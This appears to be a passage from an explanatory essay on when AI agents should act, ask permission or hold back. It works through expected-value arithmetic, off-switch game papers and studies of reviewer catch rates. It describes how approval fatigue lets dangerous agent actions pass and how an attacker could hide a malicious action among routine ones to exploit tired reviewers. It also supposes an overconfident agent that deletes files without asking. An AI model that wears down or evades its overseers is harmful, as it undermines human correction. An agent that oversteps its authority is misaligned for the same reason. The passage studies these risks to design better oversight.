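The 13.6% catch rate comes from the paid testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, and the 89% rate from the software classifier in the same study. With a user like those testers, the agent should leave the files alone. Even if the question were free, the result of asking would improve by only five cents, to −$7.48. Asking breaks even with holding back at a catch rate of about 51%.

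Real catch rates could be higher or lower than that figure, as they were in the smaller experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues. All these reviewers judged the actions of coding agents or simulated assistants, and nobody knows how well people would catch a bad investment or an unwise gift.

The catch rate also changes Horvitz's thresholds. With a perfect reviewer, asking is the best choice for any *p* from 0.005% to 99.5%. The upper threshold, above which the agent should hold back, falls to 8.3% at a catch rate of 89% and to 1.1% at a catch rate of 13.6%.

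An express grant made in advance works differently because it lowers *p*. If the user has written "delete the 2023 test files", the agent is less likely to be wrong about what the user wants. The figure of 0.2% is only an assumption, but *p* doesn't have to fall that far. Acting beats holding back once *p* is below about 1%, so cutting it by slightly more than half is enough. After the grant, a further question to a user with a 13.6% catch rate would add 22 cents. But a grant lowers *p* only if the user thought about the act, and *p* stays roughly the same if the user signed a mandate without reading it.

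If the agent instead moves the files to a recycle bin, a mistake costs $5 of somebody's time. Acting then yields $9.70, while asking a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes yields $9.66, because the question costs more than the mistakes it prevents. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated users. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the agent often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Making acts reversible can therefore help more than reducing the cost of questions.

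### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the same three options for a robot that wants to serve a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off. The paper proves that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad.

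The file example gives the same result when *r* is 100% and *c* is zero. Asking is then worth (1 − *p*) × *G*, or $9.80. That is $20 more than acting (*p* × *L*) and $9.80 more than holding back.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues account for human error. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their formula for human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and even the least reliable human approves a harmful act no more than half the time. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, though they had nothing of their own at stake. The game's model of human mistakes doesn't cover a habit of saying yes, which is worse than random error.

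Users can also refuse things they want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like a certain hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 points on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the user answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better, mainly because a user who says no by mistake misses out on a good hotel.

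To include such mistakes, let *f* be the share of wanted acts that the user refuses:

advantage of asking over acting = *p* × *r* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* − *c*

Because users sometimes refuse actions they want, asking can be worse than acting without asking, even when the question takes the user no effort. In the recycle-bin case, with a 13.6% catch rate, acting becomes better if the user refuses just one wanted deletion in 700. When the loss is $1,000, the user would have to refuse 28% of wanted deletions before acting became better. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 8% of harmless requests when the prompts were short. Mistaken refusals are therefore a good reason not to ask about trivial acts, but a weak reason not to ask about serious ones.

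Neth's example also shows how asking for permission differs from asking for information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. But Good's decision maker is free to act however they like after learning the answer, while an agent that asks for permission has to accept a refusal. An agent that is very confident in its own judgment may expect a refusal to be a mistake, and so prefer not to ask.

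That confidence may be misplaced. Suppose the agent puts the chance that somebody needs the files at 0.001% when it is really 2%. It then estimates that asking even a perfect reviewer would save only one cent on average, less than the question costs. So it deletes the files, at an average loss of $10.20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. More reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort rose.

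An express-grant rule doesn't use the agent's estimate of *p*, so it applies however sure the agent is. It will sometimes block an act that the agent was right about, but if the user is available, the agent then only has to ask one question.

### Why the fiftieth question costs more

*p*, *L* and *r* vary from act to act, but most calculations of this kind treat *c* as fixed. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate how much an answer would improve their choice, and ask only if the improvement exceeded a set penalty per question. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned one in 18 of 20 conditions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is a simplification to keep the penalty the same however many questions the model has already asked.

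Approval fatigue breaks that assumption, because each question lowers the catch rate for later ones. In Anthropic's study, the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose an agent asks 50 trivial questions, each about an act with a 2% chance of a $5 loss. It then asks a serious question about an act with a 1% chance of a $1,000 loss and a $10 gain if all goes well.

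Even at the 17% catch rate, each trivial question prevents only 1.7 cents of damage on average, or 85 cents for all 50. The fall in the catch rate cuts the value of the serious question from $1.55 to $0.35, a loss of $1.20. The trivial questions would therefore do more harm than good even if answering them took no time. This assumes that fatigue caused the whole fall from 17% to 5%, which is uncertain. But the loss would be larger if several serious questions came at the end instead of one.

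So a free question always beats acting when there is only one, but may not in a long series of questions. Developers can easily overlook the attention that questions take. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they mostly measure an agent's success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of reviewer fatigue on 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action for the first 25 questions. After that, the catch rate fell by two percentage points per question until it reached 20%. When the software passed every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it passed on only the riskiest 64% of actions, that share fell to 42%. Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the results depend on the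 assumption that people tire in this way.

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In the same simulation, when the software asked about 88% of routine actions, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it asked about 26%, the reviewer was still fresh and caught the attack every time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

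### Rationing questions with a list

If the user's attention is limited, the agent should ask the questions that improve the result most. Identifying them act by act would require good estimates of *p*, which agents often lack. The possible loss, *L*, is easier to judge in advance because it depends largely on the kind of act. Permanent deletion, payments to strangers and messages to outsiders can all do serious damage, while moving a file to a recycle bin rarely does. A short list of acts that need express permission is a rough way to rank questions by *L*. The agent does everything else on implied authority, without asking.

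*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) gives an example of the opposite approach. Before its household robot picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, it asks whether it should shut off. The robot would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be almost useless. The paper argues that when asking has a drawback, the best agent will sometimes act without asking, even when it is uncertain.

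Asking selectively can also make each question more informative. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The agent knows only whether its code was written for the old system or the new one. New code crashes the old system, while old code merely fails on the new one. If the agent always asks before running the code, without describing it, the average result is 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the user can infer from the question that the code is the dangerous kind.

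A prompt that described the code would do better still, averaging 2 points, because the user could avoid every mismatch. A list therefore can't replace a clear prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 problems in the user reports it analyzed.

People will also disagree about what belongs on the list. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. With a single list, an agent would ask pragmatic users too many questions or cautious users too few. That is a reason to let users edit the list, just as LookOut's users could set their own thresholds.

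### Losses without a price

Some losses are hard to express as a value of *L*. Most respondents in the babysitter survey condemned the private movie rental, though it would have cost only a few dollars, so they evidently objected to something other than the expense. Sending a private message to the wrong person may cost no money and still be a very serious mistake.

Very different risks can also have the same average loss. A 2% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing $1 million both average $20, but only the second could bankrupt the user. A user who cares about that difference should require express authorization for some acts whose average loss looks acceptable. The files on the server may also belong to a colleague, whose loss doesn't count unless the user or the designer includes it in *L*.
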